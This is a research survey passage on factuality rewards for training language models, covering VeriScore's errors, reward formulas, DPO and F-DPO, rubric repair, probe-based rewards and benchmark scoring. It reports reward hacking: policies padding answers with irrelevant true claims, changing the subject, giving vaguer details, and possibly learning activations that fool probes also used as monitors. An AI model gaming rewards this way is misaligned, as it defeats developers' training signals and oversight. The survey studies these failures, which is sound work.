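Chen, Kulikov and colleagues computed their reward with VeriScore, an automatic claim checker that works in three steps.

1. A language model extracts the verifiable claims from the response.
2. A search engine looks for web pages about each claim.
3. A language model compares each claim with the search results and labels it supported or unsupported.

The original program runs most of its steps one after another and takes two minutes per response. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by sending all the sentences to the extraction model at once, running the searches in parallel and verifying the claims in batches. Their training run had about 4,000 prompts with four responses each. Checking those 16,000 responses one at a time would take about 22 days at the old speed and 22 hours at the new one. The faster checker used 32 high-end GPUs, compared with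 40 for the rest of the training run. Human verification, at an earlier estimate of $4 per response, would cost about $64,000 for the run.

Mistakes can enter at every step of scoring. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, the two runs extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. VeriScore also counted bare song titles as supported claims, and it credited one biography twice for calling its subject a community leader.

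The search step causes errors because a true claim gets the same label as a false one when the search finds no evidence for it. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the untrained model's measured precision fell from 35% to 14%.

Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand to test the verification step. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If these rates held for biographies in general, where VeriScore accepts about 35% of claims, it would reject about 98% of the unsupported claims but also about 40% of the supported ones. These estimates are rough because the sample was small and deliberately balanced between accepted and rejected claims, but they suggest that training a policy on this checker would give it little reward for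 inventing facts and some incentive to leave out true ones.

Bugs can also cause errors. KnowRL's released code removes an opening tag from the model's reasoning before passing it to the factuality reward. In Amatya and colleagues' runs, this bug cut the number of extracted facts from 11.8 to 5.3 per response and left two fifths of the responses with none. If the published runs had the same bug, it may help explain why the factuality term achieved so little in KnowRL's own ablation.

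To reduce the effect of unreliable checks, *FARCA* (2026) weights each claim's factual score by its reliability before averaging the scores into a reward.

### True facts about something else

If $F$ of a response's $T$ claims have support, the reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{ref}] ,$$

or −1 if the response has the wrong format. The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if an LLM judge prefers the response $y$ to one from a reference model, $y_{ref}$. The researchers call this term relevance, but the judge also considers general quality.

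They added it after early experiments in which the model learned to change the subject. For example, its answer about Leon Wildes said that details of his work were not readily available and moved on to immigration law.

The biographies of Ilse Marden show how padding can raise the reward. On precision alone, the full answer and the short one both score 0.67, while the padded one scores 0.91. If only the full answer wins the judge's comparison, it earns a higher reward than the padded one only when $\mu$ exceeds 0.24. The researchers set $\mu$ to 0.1, which can be enough when responses to the same prompt differ less in precision than these do.

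They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different reward weights and tested it on six sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
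| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but GPT-4o judged the answers to be worse. Adding a small reward for detail improved the answers' scores on both factual measures but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. The model kept precision up by adding general statements that were easy to get right but had little to do with the question.

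The relevance term fixed most of this. Compared with rewarding precision alone, it raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered precision by only 1.6. Increasing the detail reward brought the padding back. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the model made 88% more supported claims than the untrained one, but its win rate fell below 50% again.

The ablation shows that a factuality reward needs a quality term beside it, but it has no run with relevance alone, so it doesn't test whether a quality term also needs a factuality reward. The closest substitute is the quality-judge run in the Binary RAR experiments, where the share of incorrect claims in long answers did not fall. However, that run used different models, prompts and judge instructions from the ablation.

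Amatya and colleagues found the same loophole when they retrained the model on a much smaller budget. They asked a version trained without the relevance term for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named three famous ones, which scored 0.93 for factuality. The relevance term would have withheld at most 0.1 from that answer, and an honest attempt at an obscure person's biography would probably score far below 0.93. The term is therefore weakest on the questions where changing the subject raises the score most.

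Their counts also show that a loophole in the reward doesn't prove that training made the model exploit it. About 36% of the retrained model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, but the untrained model wrote such claims too. Subtracting the relevant supported claims from all supported claims leaves 1.1 irrelevant ones per biography after training, down from 1.4, and 4.4 per response to general instructions, up from 4.0. The automatic relevance filter is also too strict, since human labelers agreed with only 55% of its removals. The falling win rates in the full-length runs are stronger evidence that training increases padding.

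### What changes when training is offline

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also trained the model offline. They sampled ten responses to each prompt in advance and scored them with VeriScore. In supervised training, the model imitated the most precise of the ten. They then applied DPO to about 3,700 pairs of responses, each with the largest available difference in precision.

| Training | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
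|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Supervised, then GRPO with precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

DPO and GRPO reached almost the same precision, but DPO lost far more comparisons. The researchers credit GRPO's advantage to both their reward and the use of fresh responses from the policy. The ablation helps separate the two, because it includes a GRPO model trained on precision alone, and the DPO pairs also took no account of relevance. That GRPO model had a win rate of 43.5%. Of the 16.6 points between DPO and the best GRPO model, about 6 are associated with the change of algorithm and about 11 with the relevance term.

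### Saying less

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone can shorten answers, because stating one fact correctly is much easier than stating fifty. But in their own precision-only run, supported claims rose from 17.5 after supervised training to 30.0.

The 1 in the denominator may be part of the explanation. Amatya and colleagues point out that it makes the first term rise with the number of claims when precision stays the same. The formula therefore contains a small reward for detail even when $\lambda$ is zero. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 0.5, one with nine scores 0.9, and one with thirty scores 0.97.

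Other factuality training does shorten answers. The supervised model above lost a quarter of its supported claims because the most precise of ten responses tends to be short. For DPO, the researchers had to keep the two responses in each pair within about 10% of each other in length. Wang and colleagues saw response length drop sharply within a few steps when they rewarded the distilled DeepSeek model for grounding alone. Their reward was all-or-nothing, so adding a sentence could lose the reward but not increase it.

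FAITH, a method built around short questions, is the extreme case in Amatya and colleagues' comparison. Its biographies averaged three words and had the highest precision of any method, at 37%. They became this short during supervised training on short answers, before reinforcement learning began, but the metric still rewarded their brevity.

Training can lower the error rate without shortening answers. Amatya and colleagues also tested the released model from FactAlign, which trains on responses and sentences labelled as factually good or bad. It made about as many claims per answer as the model it started from (45 against 46), but unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 and supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4.

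General quality rewards can cause omission too. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write long image captions. In two comparison runs, the reward was a single score from 0 to 10, which Gemini 3 Pro gave each caption with access to the image. Hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more of the important details. This is some evidence that a general judge with access to the source material can reduce fabrication without a separate factuality term, although part of the reduction came from describing less.

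The omissions were worst when the judge had no reference caption, probably because judges detect false content more easily than missing content. The reward does not penalize omissions that the judge misses. When the researchers removed the reference caption in an evaluation, Gemini detected 36% fewer hallucinations and 45% fewer missing facts in the same captions.

*ClaimDiff-RL* instead scores individual errors. The judge lists differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, checks each difference against the image, and grades any error on a three-level severity scale. One version of the reward compares the model's error total with the reference caption's. Changing the weights on the three levels changes how many omissions the model makes to avoid a hallucination.

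| Weights, mildest to most severe | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

In the first step down the table, each hallucination avoided adds about half a missing fact, and in the second step it adds slightly more. No setting has both the fewest hallucinations and the fewest missing facts, so a developer has to decide how much an omission matters. Three human experts found that 87% of Gemini's labels in the evaluation were correct, which makes these averages usable but not precise.

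### Claims too vague to check

VeriScore counts only verifiable claims, so a sentence such as "her work left a lasting mark on engineering" doesn't lower the score. It also gives a broad claim the same credit as a specific one. A policy could therefore protect its score by writing that Marden won her medal "later in her career" instead of giving the year. That is better than giving a wrong year, but if the policy could have given the right one, the reader loses a fact with no drop in the reward.

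The clearest observations come from an earlier line of work on summaries. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained models to write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. Their reward came from an entailment model, which reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second. For an article $x$ and a summary $y$, the total reward was

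$$R = (1-\alpha)\log \Pr(x \text{ entails } y) + \alpha\log\frac{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}{\pi_\theta(y|x)} .$$

The second part is a KL penalty, and the researchers tried weights of 0.1 and 0.2 for it.

Roit and colleagues then examined 60 summaries for which the entailment model's label changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, such as a place or a time. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader. In a summary about two astronauts, for example, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth". This change counts as gaming only if the article mentioned Florida, because the policy would then have removed a supported detail.

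The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, gamed the reward by learning to write summaries half as long as the reference summaries. The models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed their average summary length only slightly.

Vagueness can also take the form of hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* treats phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B" as errors when the image is clear, and it also multiplies the reward by

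$$\exp\big(-c\cdot\max(0,\, n_{amb}-n_{free})\big),$$

where $n_{amb}$ is the number of ambiguous phrases, $n_{free}$ is an allowance that depends on length, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The allowance matters because hedging is honest when the model really is unsure, and a general judge may already favour confident errors.

Models might game factuality rewards by giving vague long answers to open questions, but this has still been predicted more than measured. Binary RAR's policy wrote short, uninformative answers when the KL penalty was too weak, which is close to the predicted behavior. Counts of supported claims can't show whether answers have become vaguer because they don't record how specific each claim is.

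### Does the writing get worse?

A model trained to avoid errors might write stilted text or copy its source word for word. To check for this, Roit and colleagues had three raters answer yes-or-no questions about each of 100 summaries. The table shows the percentage of positive answers for the 11-billion-parameter model.

| Question | Before reinforcement learning | After, with $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
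| Is the summary comprehensible? | 99.0 | 98.7 |
| Does the article support it? | 27.3 | 56.6 |
| Does it cover the main point? | 61.6 | 78.0 |
| Is it concise? | 35.0 | 61.0 |

Comprehensibility barely changed, and the other ratings improved. The summaries became less similar to the reference summaries, but those are a poor standard because raters found support for only 23.6% of them. An automatic measure showed no tendency to copy long passages from the articles.

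The human ratings also help show whether the policy learned to exploit the entailment model. That model classified 63.9% of summaries as supported before training and 94.7% after, far more than the raters did both times. But its figure rose by 31 points and the raters' by 29, and such similar gains are hard to explain if the policy had mainly learned to exploit the reward. The remaining errors were largely ones the reward could not detect. For example, one summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. He had held that post, but the article didn't mention it.

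These were single sentences, so the result may not hold for answers several paragraphs long. Papers from 2025 and 2026 more often try to prevent a loss of fluency than measure it. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* adds a penalty for excessive length and a preference reward model to keep answers readable. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) has an LLM judge grade the readability and coherence of summaries from 1 to 5.

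*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) reports that such protection was unnecessary in content moderation. One model summarises a post and is rewarded if the resulting moderation decision is correct. The researchers considered separate terms for faithfulness and fluency but gave both a weight of zero, because the correctness reward and a KL penalty were enough to maintain both. This supports the view that faithfulness can emerge without its own reward term, but the case is favourable. An invented detail that changes the moderation decision already lowers the reward, whereas a wrong date in a biography usually doesn't.

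Win rates don't measure fluency alone either. GPT-4o may have preferred the untrained model to the DPO-trained one because of irrelevant content, awkward writing or both. Irrelevant content is the more likely cause, given the padding that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues describe.

### Losses that may come from somewhere else

Factuality training can also damage abilities unrelated to long factual answers. Wang and colleagues' grounding-only reward, for instance, roughly halved Qwen's win rate in creative writing. But most methods combine a factuality reward with supervised training, and the supervised stage can cause the damage.

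When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with the VeriScore method, its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. Accuracy was already 23.6% after the supervised stage alone, so the factuality reward caused almost none of the decline. The supervised examples had taught the model a new output format, which it rarely used properly on short questions.

Amatya and colleagues tried to repeat FLAME at its original size of 70 billion parameters, and their results make the claim that it doesn't reduce helpfulness look much less secure. FLAME again beat standard training on factual precision in biographies, by 2.6 points compared with 5.6 in the original work. But it won only 37.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the standard model, down from the 51.2% that Lin and colleagues reported. Amatya and colleagues had to use different reward models and a newer judge, so they can't say whether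 the factuality training caused the lower win rate.

### Reading the reward from inside the model

Checking claims takes a lot of computation because each one needs a search and at least one more model call. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, tried to reduce that computation by taking the reward signal from the model's own activations. *Features as Rewards* describes the method, which Goodfire's researchers applied to Gemma-3-12B-IT.

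1. The model writes long answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro uses web search to label the claims in them as supported or hallucinated.
2. The researchers train probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to find claims and predict those labels.
3. When the probes flag a claim, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a repair.
4. Other probes, trained on Gemini's grades of earlier repairs, score the new one. The reward multiplies that score by ratings of whether the repair is legible and on topic.

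The reward scores how well the model handles a suspected error, not the original answer. Computing it for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

Most of the reported 58% reduction in hallucinations requires the probes to keep running while the model answers. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model writing fewer false claims unaided. Inserting repairs into the answer as the model wrote it made the rest of the text more careful, which accounted for another 35 points, and the repairs themselves accounted for 13. The untrained model hallucinated roughly 31% less with the same probes and inserted repairs.

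The side effects were small. Without the inserted repairs, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not learned to say less. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less. In rare cases, repeated or severe repairs made the text degenerate.

Gemini also compared 1,000 pairs of answers for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, and chose the trained model's answer in 50.9% of them. This near-even split suggests that training did little harm to style. It also suggests that a judge told to consider accuracy may barely respond when hallucinations fall by 10%, which would make its preferences a weak training signal.

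A policy that earns reward from a probe may learn to produce activations that mislead the probe. Developers also use probes to monitor models, so they would then lose a monitor as well as a reward signal. Goodfire guards against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the policy's text, so the policy can change what it writes but not how the copy represents it. The probes that first flag a suspicious claim give no reward, so training never directly optimizes against them.

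After training, the researchers ran the reward probes on the policy's own activations and used them to choose the best of 32 repairs. The chosen repairs were about as good as those chosen with the frozen copy, so the probes still worked on the trained model. That test covered one run of 360 steps, and Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades. A frozen copy can't stop the policy from finding text that the probe misjudges, as policies do with ordinary reward models. The researchers acknowledge that further optimisation might make evading the probe easier than learning to repair errors.

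## Can factuality enter training without a separate reward term?

Running a fact-checker inside reinforcement learning is slow, and the policy can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. A developer can instead run the checker in advance to choose or correct the preference pairs the model learns from. The developer can also keep the reward a single score by giving an ordinary judge the evidence it lacks or by adding factual items to a rubric. Each method still requires someone to supply information about what is true.

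### Preference pairs ranked by truth

DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, so a developer can change what the model learns by changing which response is marked as better. The use of such pairs for factuality goes back to *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). They worked with 7-billion-parameter Llama models in four steps.

1. A model writes ten short biographies of each of 296 people, and six answers to each of 900 medical questions.
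2. An automatic scorer estimates how truthful each response is.
3. Every two responses to the same prompt form a pair, with the more truthful one preferred. This gives about 13,000 pairs per task, minus ties.
4. DPO trains the model on the pairs.

The researchers tried two scorers. One, FActScore, checks each claim against Wikipedia. The other uses no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "In what year did Ilse Marden receive the Hallam Medal?", and the model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one, so eight matches give 0.4. The response's score is the average of its claims' scores.

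The second scorer measures confidence in the model's most common answer, even when the claim differs from it. If the model answers 1964 in 18 of the 20 attempts, a biography that gives the year as 1971 still gets 0.9 for that claim. The score therefore depends on how well the model knows the topic, and training on it should mainly teach the model to choose topics it knows.

The table gives results for biographies by Llama-2 7B. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's own version, trained on human preferences.

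| Model | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1 |
| Then DPO, pairs ranked by FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5 |
| Then DPO, pairs ranked by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat, then DPO with FActScore pairs | 19.9 | 4.1 | 83.1 |

Both kinds of pairs removed about 60% of the wrong claims, but only the FActScore pairs also raised the number of correct ones. The confidence pairs needed no outside source of truth, so the model already had information that could have prevented many of its errors. It didn't use that information until the training pairs favored doing so.

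The last two rows bear most directly on whether general preferences are enough. After preference training, Llama-2-Chat still made errors in biographies that another round of training on factual pairs could remove without losing correct claims. On medical questions, the same step only lowered wrong claims from 5.5 to 5.25 per answer.

Human raters confirmed much of the improvement. Using the relevant Wikipedia article, they rated the precision of Llama-1's biographies at 58% after supervised training and 85% after DPO, a rise about as large as FActScore's. On medical answers, precision rose by 18 points according to the raters and 27 according to FActScore, so part of that gain may be specific to the scorer. DPO also changed the writing style. GPT-4 judged Llama-1 less conversational after DPO than after supervised training in 31 of 40 comparisons, and some biographies no longer followed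 chronological order.

The preference pairs rank responses only by factuality, so factuality is the whole training objective. These results therefore do not support the idea that factuality emerges without its own training signal. Tian and colleagues leave open how to combine such rankings with the rewards used in ordinary RLHF.

### Correcting ordinary preference data

A developer could instead keep an ordinary preference dataset and fix only the pairs in which the preferred answer is false. For example, annotators might prefer a confident, well-written answer that calls Sydney the capital of Australia to one that just says "Canberra". Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) present a method for fixing such pairs, called F-DPO, in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*.

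F-DPO uses GPT-4o-mini to label each response in a public preference dataset as factual ($h=0$) or hallucinated ($h=1$). When the preferred response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. All other pairs keep their original order, so the preference between two equally factual responses still reflects style and helpfulness. To create extra pairs that differ mainly in factual accuracy, the researchers also had a language model insert two or three errors into correct answers. The final set has 45,000 pairs.

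F-DPO also changes the training objective. Ordinary DPO tracks how far the policy has moved towards the preferred response $y_w$ and away from the rejected one $y_l$, relative to the reference model:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)} .$$

F-DPO subtracts a margin when only the preferred response is factual, and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big), \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w .$$

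The main experiments use λ = 100. If β = 0.1 and $m = 50$, ordinary DPO scales the gradient to less than 1% of its maximum, because the pair already counts as learned. With the margin, the scale is still above 99%. F-DPO therefore keeps widening the gap between true and false responses long after ordinary DPO would have nearly stopped.

The margin has its own weight, λ, so it is effectively a separate factuality term. Swapping the labels is a clearer example of training for factuality without such a term, and Chaduvula and colleagues tested the two separately. The table gives hallucination rates in percent on held-out prompts, counting a response as hallucinated if GPT-4o-mini scores its factuality below 5 out of 10.

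| Model | Untrained | Ordinary DPO | Swapped labels only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

Swapping the labels lowered the rate in all five models, by 7% to 55% relative to ordinary DPO. For Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B, this did little more than reverse the increase caused by ordinary DPO. Adding the margin lowered the rate much further in four of the five models. The margin-only results for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B match on every reported measure, which may be a copying error.

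Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models the researchers trained. This result may not hold for ordinary preference data, because the researchers had added corrupted answers and rebalanced the dataset by factuality label. It therefore may not be evidence against factuality emerging without a separate reward term.

The factuality measure also captures things other than truth. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and the test scores. Its labelling instructions counted vague answers and missing critical facts as hallucinations, so the labels partly reward completeness. In scoring, it gave 1 out of 10 for factuality to a response that played along with a request to help bypass a government agency's encryption, and 9 to a version that refused. Some of the measured gain may therefore reflect fuller answers or more refusals. On a sample, however, human annotators'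 judgements correlated strongly with GPT-4o-mini's ($r = 0.8$).

F-DPO's benefit was smaller on other prompts. Hallucination rates on AlpacaEval were mostly below 3% before training, and Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0% after F-DPO, although it had fallen fivefold on the held-out prompts. On TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions, however, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

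The results give fairly good evidence that a truth signal can work when it is built into the preference data, and that a small model benefits when the signal is also given extra weight. Fixed pairs have a practical advantage over a live checker because the policy can't learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. But they can't penalise new kinds of error that appear during training.

### Giving the judge the evidence

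A judge that lacks evidence can miss an invented detail even when instructed to penalise false claims. In 2023, Factually Augmented RLHF addressed this for models that answer questions about images by giving the reward model image captions and other facts to compare with the response. The reward was still a single judgement of the response. In the earlier notation, the extra facts raise the chance of detection, $d$, without changing the deduction, $c$.

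This moves the factuality signal into the judge's input. Whether it also supports the idea that factuality can emerge from a general reward depends on where the evidence comes from. When a user asks for a summary, the prompt already contains the source document, so any judge that reads the prompt can check the summary against it. A general reward might then reduce fabrication without any special setup. The corrected rerun of the story-question experiment is consistent with this, since accuracy rose with the reward once the reward model could read the story. A request for a biography comes with no document, so someone has to search for evidence and give it to the judge.

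Access to evidence is not enough if the judge gives errors little weight. This may have happened with InstructGPT, whose contractors could read the source text.

### Factual items in a rubric

A rubric can include truth as one of its items. Suppose a rubric for Ilse Marden's biography has one item for each of the five points in her record, plus a sixth that reads "contains no false or unsupported claims". With equal weights, the reward is

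$$R = \tfrac{5}{6}\,C + \tfrac{1}{6}\,G ,$$

where $C$ is the share of the five points covered and $G$ is 1 if the answer passes the sixth item. This is the same formula as a coverage reward with a dedicated grounding term. Calling $G$ a rubric item changes only how the developer sets its weight, which now depends on how many other items the rubric happens to have.

That weight can be too small. The full answer, with four points and two hallucinations, scores 4/6, while the short answer, with two points and no errors, scores 3/6. When an answer has no errors, a correct guess at a missing point gains 1/6 and a wrong one loses 1/6, so guessing raises the policy's expected score if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. Once the answer contains an error, the sixth item is already lost. Further wrong guesses then don't lower the score, so guessing at a missing point raises the expected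 score whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Rubrics written by language models may leave out the sixth item. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric generated for a question about the capital of France. The rubric checked only that the response named Paris, so a response that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks.

Their method looks for such gaps before training starts.

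1. An attacker model writes an answer that passes every item but has a serious defect.
2. A verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks. A quality judge that doesn't see the rubric confirms that the defect is real and harmful.
3. A repair model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision if the flawed answer now fails at least one item and a reviewer finds the other valid items intact.
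4. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted change.

Repairing rubrics in this way raised their accuracy at picking the better of two responses from 70.1% to 77.1%, averaged over nine test sets. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer. On one benchmark, the average rose from 4.4 to 4.7 items.

Yang and colleagues then trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on each kind of rubric. The repaired rubrics produced better win rates, even after correcting for length, but they did not measure hallucination. The closest figure they report is accuracy on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. Compared with training on unrepaired rubrics, accuracy was 0.4 points lower for the smallest model and 1.5 and 2.7 points higher for the other two. These differences are small and mixed, so they are weak evidence about hallucination.

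More rounds of repair also can't make a rubric complete, because no list can name every false statement in advance. An item that checks whether the response places Paris in Europe catches one error, but the policy could still put the city on the Rhine. A general item such as "contains no false claims" covers every error, but the judge then needs evidence to find them. A rubric can therefore include factuality in the reward, but the signal has to come from checking claims against evidence.

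### Changing what benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to the public benchmarks developers use to compare models, rather than to any single reward. Most of these benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Under that scoring, as under a correctness reward, abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model as grader, and the grading instructions may score an honest "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

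They argue that adding more hallucination tests won't fix this. A single test can stop a model from opening every reply with "Certainly" because dropping the word doesn't lower its scores on other tests, but abstaining does lower them. Suppose a model faces ten benchmarks and can either guess or abstain on the 20% of questions where its guesses are right a quarter of the time. Abstaining lowers its score by 5 points on each of nine accuracy benchmarks. If the tenth measures hallucination and its score rises by 15 points, the average over all ten still falls by 3 points.

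Their remedy is to change the scoring of the benchmarks that developers already use, such as the programming test SWE-bench. Each question would state a confidence target $t$, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points, as under a ternary reward with λ set by the target. (For $t = 0.75$ the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

Some hallucination tests and school examinations already penalise wrong answers. The proposal's new step is to state the target in the question. If the penalty is hidden, the ranking of models depends on its size, with harsher penalties favouring models that answer less often, so developers have no reason to agree on which model is better. If the question states the target, one model can be best at every target by adjusting how often it answers. Evaluators can check this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rate as the target changes.

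A developer that optimised for such benchmarks in training would penalise confident errors through the general score, without a separate factuality term. The proposal is an argument for a better correctness reward, and it doesn't support the idea that present-day rewards produce low hallucination on their own.

The 2025 paper trains no model to test this. The experiments with binary and ternary rewards show that models learn to guess when the training reward gives nothing for abstaining. The paper's causal argument also depends on public benchmarks influencing the rewards that developers choose, and the experiments don't show how strong that influence is. Stating a target may not be enough by itself. When Mohamadi and colleagues warned models of heavy penalties, the models almost never abstained, and training on stated targets has had mixed results.

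Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A score with three outcomes counts a trivial slip the same as a dangerous falsehood and doesn't account for hedged answers. Scoring long answers requires some measure of how many errors they contain. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still scores better by guessing when its search fails.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since published a peer-reviewed version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They list retrieval, consistency checks and reinforcement learning from human feedback among the effective mitigations, but note that hallucination persists in the best models.

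### What developers' own results can establish

Three of that work's four authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, so it also gives some idea of how researchers at a leading developer see the problem. In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They also say that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer a model could find. On this view, making models more capable can't remove hallucination unless they also learn when to abstain.

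The 2025 paper reprints a measurement from OpenAI's GPT-4 report. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Most of the controlled experiments lack this kind of before-and-after result for a large commercial model. However, the measurement covers confidence on a fixed set of options and provides little evidence about how often the model invents facts in open answers. Kalai and colleagues also credit post-training with reducing some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which fits InstructGPT's higher TruthfulQA score after reinforcement learning.

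These outcomes do not establish what caused them, and neither does OpenAI's statement about GPT-5's lower hallucination rate. To identify the cause, a developer would have to publish the instructions given to annotators and judges, the evidence they could see, the weight of each reward component, and results from a training run without the factuality signal.
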